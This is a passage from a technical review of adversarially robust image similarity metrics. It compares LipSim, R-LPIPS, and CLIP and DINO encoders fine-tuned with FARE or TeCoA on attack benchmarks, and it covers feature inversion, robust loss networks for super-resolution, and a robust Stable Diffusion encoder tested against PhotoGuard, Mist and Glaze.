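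For a given perturbation budget, LipSim's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy, which is a minimum, and its accuracy under any particular attack, which may miss perturbations that would fool it. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, slightly above the largest radius in the table, LipSim was still correct on 82.9 per cent of NIGHTS under attack. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, about 8/255, its accuracy was 75.3 per cent under the ordinary iterated attack but only 15.2 per cent under APGD, a version that adjusts its own step size. The published results for R-LPIPS come from the ordinary attack.

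### Fine-tuning CLIP and DINO on attacked images

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), Francesco Croce, Christian Schlarmann and colleagues started from large pretrained encoders and made the encoders themselves robust. Their main method, FARE, fine-tunes an encoder $\phi$ to give a perturbed image the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one:

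$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi_{orig}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

This is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues with a feature distance in place of the classification loss. Training needs no labels, and two passes over ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255 were enough. Because the new encoder imitates the old one, it can usually replace it in an existing system. For comparison, Croce and colleagues also used TeCoA, an older method that trains CLIP to match each perturbed image with the name of its ImageNet class.

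Their attack perturbs the reference image and leaves the two candidates alone:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\ell_{ce}\big(\big[\mathrm{sim}(x_{ref}+\delta,x_1),\;\mathrm{sim}(x_{ref}+\delta,x_2)\big],\,y\big)$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings and $y$ is the candidate that people chose. Changing the reference affects both similarities at once. The attack also resembles a realistic threat, in which someone alters an image so that a search for matching pictures returns the wrong ones.

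The table shows the percentage of correct judgements before and after 100 steps of APGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The CLIP versions use ConvNeXt, a convolutional architecture. Only R-LPIPS was trained on BAPPS.

| Metric | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim, target margin 0.5 | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 5.8 |
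| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| DINO | 90.2 | 1.1 | 71.5 | 0.1 |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 23.7 |
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.4 | 0.0 | 71.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP with FARE, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 |

On NIGHTS, the robust encoders kept most of their accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack that reduced the accuracy of the standard encoders almost to zero. LipSim's certificate covers ℓ2 perturbations, but DINO with FARE was also more accurate than LipSim under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 3, at 73.2 per cent compared with 53.1 per cent, although the robust encoders had not been trained against this attack.

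The robustness appears to be real. When Croce and colleagues increased their attack on CLIP fine-tuned with FARE from 100 to 1,000 steps, the model's accuracy on NIGHTS stayed at 74.3 per cent. A black-box attack, which uses no gradients, found no further errors. Some defences only make the gradient useless to the attacker, and these usually do worse against a black-box attack than against a white-box one.

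The results on BAPPS are much worse. DINO with FARE fell to 23.7 per cent under attack, while random guessing would score 50 per cent even under attack. The attacker reversed roughly two thirds of its correct judgements, compared with about a fifth on NIGHTS. This is probably because both copies in a BAPPS triplet come from the same patch and are often almost equally far from it, so a small shift in the reference's embedding can change which copy is closer. The test also enlarged the 64 × 64 patches to 224 × 224 pixels before the attack, which gave the attacker about 12 times as many values to alter.

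The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the kind of distortion. For DINO with FARE, accuracy fell from 81.5 to 44.7 per cent on traditional distortions such as blur and noise, from 67.7 to 9.1 per cent on frame interpolation, and from 76.9 to 22.4 per cent on the outputs of super-resolution programs. If an entrant could tamper with the images, a robust encoder would therefore give little protection to a contest that ranks super-resolution programs by similarity to the true image.

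The robust encoders are more useful for coarse decisions. Croce and colleagues built a filter for pornographic images that gives each new image the class of its nearest neighbour in a small labelled collection. With standard CLIP, the filter detected 91.6 per cent of unsafe images, but only 4.2 per cent after an attack with a budget of 8/255. With FARE, the figures were 92.2 and 75.0 per cent. The attacker had access to the encoder but not the labelled collection, so a full white-box attack might succeed more often.

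### Why agreement with people improved

Every encoder in this comparison agreed with human similarity judgements more often after adversarial training, but the same encoders became less accurate at classifying clean images, as usually happens. CLIP can classify an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of class names. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.8 per cent to 62.6 per cent with FARE and 67.1 per cent with TeCoA. Its average accuracy on 13 other datasets fell from 71.6 per cent to 60.2 per cent with FARE and 56.2 per cent with TeCoA.

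Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses non-robust features and leaves robust ones, which follow the meaning of an image more closely. The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues help explain why this could improve similarity metrics but harm ImageNet classification. An ImageNet label describes what is in the photograph, so a pattern too faint to see may still help to predict it. A similarity judgement depends on what a viewer notices, so such patterns are mostly noise in a similarity metric.

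Suppose that visible features contribute 4 to the first copy's distance from the original and 5 to the second's, while invisible features contribute 3 and 1. People prefer the first copy, but the metric ranks the second as closer because its total distance is 6 rather than 7. A metric without the invisible features would rank the copies as people do.

FARE is a useful test of this idea because its loss on clean images starts at zero. Without perturbations, the encoder would not change, so the extra training alone can't explain the improvement. With TeCoA, the class names could also have contributed. But FARE may help for a different reason than the one proposed. For instance, it might train the encoder to ignore all fine detail, including detail that people can see but rarely consider when comparing objects. Croce and colleagues mention a related finding that robust classifiers rely more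 on shape and less on texture, as people do.

The improvement disappeared on NIGHTS after the encoders were trained on human judgements from that dataset, with CLIP scoring 95.4 per cent and CLIP with FARE 95.3. The standard encoder must already contain the information needed for these judgements, and training on them can make it rely on the relevant features. On BAPPS, which was not used in this training, CLIP with FARE still scored higher than CLIP, at 74.9 per cent compared with 71.2.

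The benefit does not extend to every task. On retrieving photographs of the same Paris landmark, CLIP's average precision fell from 74.6 to 64.1 with FARE and to 58.8 with TeCoA, probably because telling one old building from another requires fine detail. On a test based on people's choices of the odd one out of three objects, FARE raised CLIP's accuracy only from 50.7 to 51.2 per cent, and TeCoA lowered it to 48.1.

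### Recovering an image from its embedding

Croce and colleagues also looked for images that an encoder considers identical to a given photograph. They started from a grey image with faint noise and adjusted its pixels for 500 steps to bring its embedding as close as possible to the photograph's:

$$\max_{\hat x}\;\cos\big(\phi(\hat x),\,\phi(x)\big)$$

The image reconstructed with standard CLIP looked like coloured noise, although its embedding almost matched the target. Reconstructions with the robust encoders showed the photograph's subject, colours and layout, and sometimes even small lettering, although the embedding has only 640 numbers. Gatys and colleagues could recover photographs from early VGG layers, but those layers hold far more numbers than CLIP's final embedding.

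To check this without relying on sample pictures, Croce and colleagues reconstructed 100 photographs with each encoder and used the other encoders to compare the reconstructions with the originals. The table gives the average cosine similarity, where 1 means identical embeddings.

| Reconstructed with | Judged by CLIP | Judged by DINO | Judged by DINO with FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
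| CLIP with FARE | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The image that CLIP scored as a near-perfect match for the original had almost no similarity to it under DINO, because optimising CLIP's similarity had exploited quirks specific to CLIP. By contrast, the reconstructions from robust versions of CLIP also matched the original under encoders with different training and a different architecture.

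The reconstructions still differed from the originals. Starting from different noise, the optimiser sometimes moved the subject slightly or produced its mirror image. Reconstructions from DINO with FARE often had a pattern of square blocks, which Croce and colleagues attribute to the architecture's division of the image into patches.

### Robust metrics as training losses

Feature inversion resembles training with a perceptual loss because in both cases an optimiser searches for an image with a small feature distance from a target. The better reconstructions from robust encoders therefore give reason to expect that these encoders would also make better loss networks. However, the two situations differ in several ways.

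Resistance to small perturbations keeps the distance from growing too fast, but a loss must also be large when the picture looks wrong. A network that gave every image the same embedding would have a Lipschitz constant of zero, and no attack could increase its distances, yet it would be useless as a loss. LipSim's certificate therefore offers no protection against the first attack of Kettunen and colleagues, which makes a large visible change at a small distance. FARE rules out a constant embedding because it requires each image to keep its original embedding, and the inversion test shows that its encoders resist at least one search for meaningless matches. Ghazanfari and colleagues list feature inversion as future work.

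Super-resolution also needs every edge in the right place. An encoder that tolerates a shifted or mirrored subject can't ensure this on its own, so a network trained with it would also need a pixel loss or features from earlier layers. But Ilyas and colleagues found the early layers of an ordinary VGG-16 to be fairly robust already, so these layers have less to gain from adversarial training. Johnson and colleagues used one of them for super-resolution and still obtained a cross-hatch pattern, so fragile features may not be the main cause of the pattern.

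*Enhancing Perceptual Loss with Adversarial Feature Matching for Super-Resolution* (2020) attributes such patterns to a mismatch between the loss network's original task and enlarging images. To address this, it adds a loss on the features of a GAN's discriminator; "adversarial" in the title refers to the GAN. If this explanation is right, adversarial training on ImageNet would not remove the patterns, because the loss network would still have learned a different task.

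Only an experiment can settle this question. A brief search found no super-resolution network trained with an adversarially trained or Lipschitz-constrained loss network. The closest results are the small improvements Kettunen and colleagues obtained with E-LPIPS. In style transfer, Nakano used a robust ResNet to optimise individual images, not to train a transformation network.

A suitable experiment would train one super-resolution architecture twice, once with a standard encoder as the loss network and once with its FARE version, keeping the layers, the pixel loss and the data the same. Viewers would compare the outputs, and a white-box attack on each trained network's input would measure its robustness. Viewers could prefer the outputs of the network trained with the robust loss even if that network is less robust to attack. The theorem of Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad gives a reason to expect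 this, since a loss that brought the outputs very close to perfect realism and consistency would force a deterministic network to become more sensitive.

### A robust encoder trained with ordinary LPIPS

A network can also become robust while its loss stays fragile. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's encoder $E$ and left its decoder $D$ unchanged. For each training image $x$, a ten-step attack with a budget of 8/255 looks for the perturbation that spoils the reconstruction most, as measured by pixel error and ordinary LPIPS:

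$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\;\big\|D(E(x+\delta))-x\big\|_2^2+\lambda\,d_{LPIPS}\big(D(E(x+\delta)),\,x\big)$$

The encoder then learns to reduce the same quantity. An additional term, which Lee and colleagues call the originality loss, keeps the encoder's codes for clean images close to those of the original encoder, so that the rest of Stable Diffusion can still use them. Training took 5,000 steps on 100,000 images.

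The new encoder was tested on photographs protected by PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze. Stable Diffusion edited the protected and unprotected versions of 100 photographs, and the table gives the FID between the two sets of results. A high FID means the protection disrupted the editing.

| Protection | Original encoder | Robust encoder |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 |
| Mist | 146.1 | 60.5 |
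| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 |

The robust encoder removed much of the effect of all three tools, even though its training loss included a metric that is itself easy to attack. This shows that a robust encoder can weaken the protection of artworks, at least for image editing. Such tools normally compute their perturbations on a standard encoder, so someone with access to the robust encoder might still find perturbations that work better against it.

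Lee and colleagues report that adversarial training also improved image quality. On clean photographs from the COCO dataset, the reconstructions' PSNR rose from 23.7 to 24.5 decibels and FID improved from 8.8 to 7.9, while LPIPS distance grew slightly, from 0.14 to 0.15. But they did not compare these results with those of an encoder fine-tuned for the same number of steps on unperturbed images. The fine-tuning also left out the GAN loss used to train the original autoencoder, and dropping a GAN loss tends to raise PSNR by itself.

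The originality loss controls a trade-off between resisting perturbations and staying compatible with the original encoder. Reducing its weight to a tenth of the usual value raised the PSNR of images reconstructed from PhotoGuard's perturbed pictures from 27.2 to 28.4 decibels. Removing it raised the PSNR on clean COCO photographs to 26.6 decibels, but worsened the FID to 15.5 and the LPIPS distance to 0.23.
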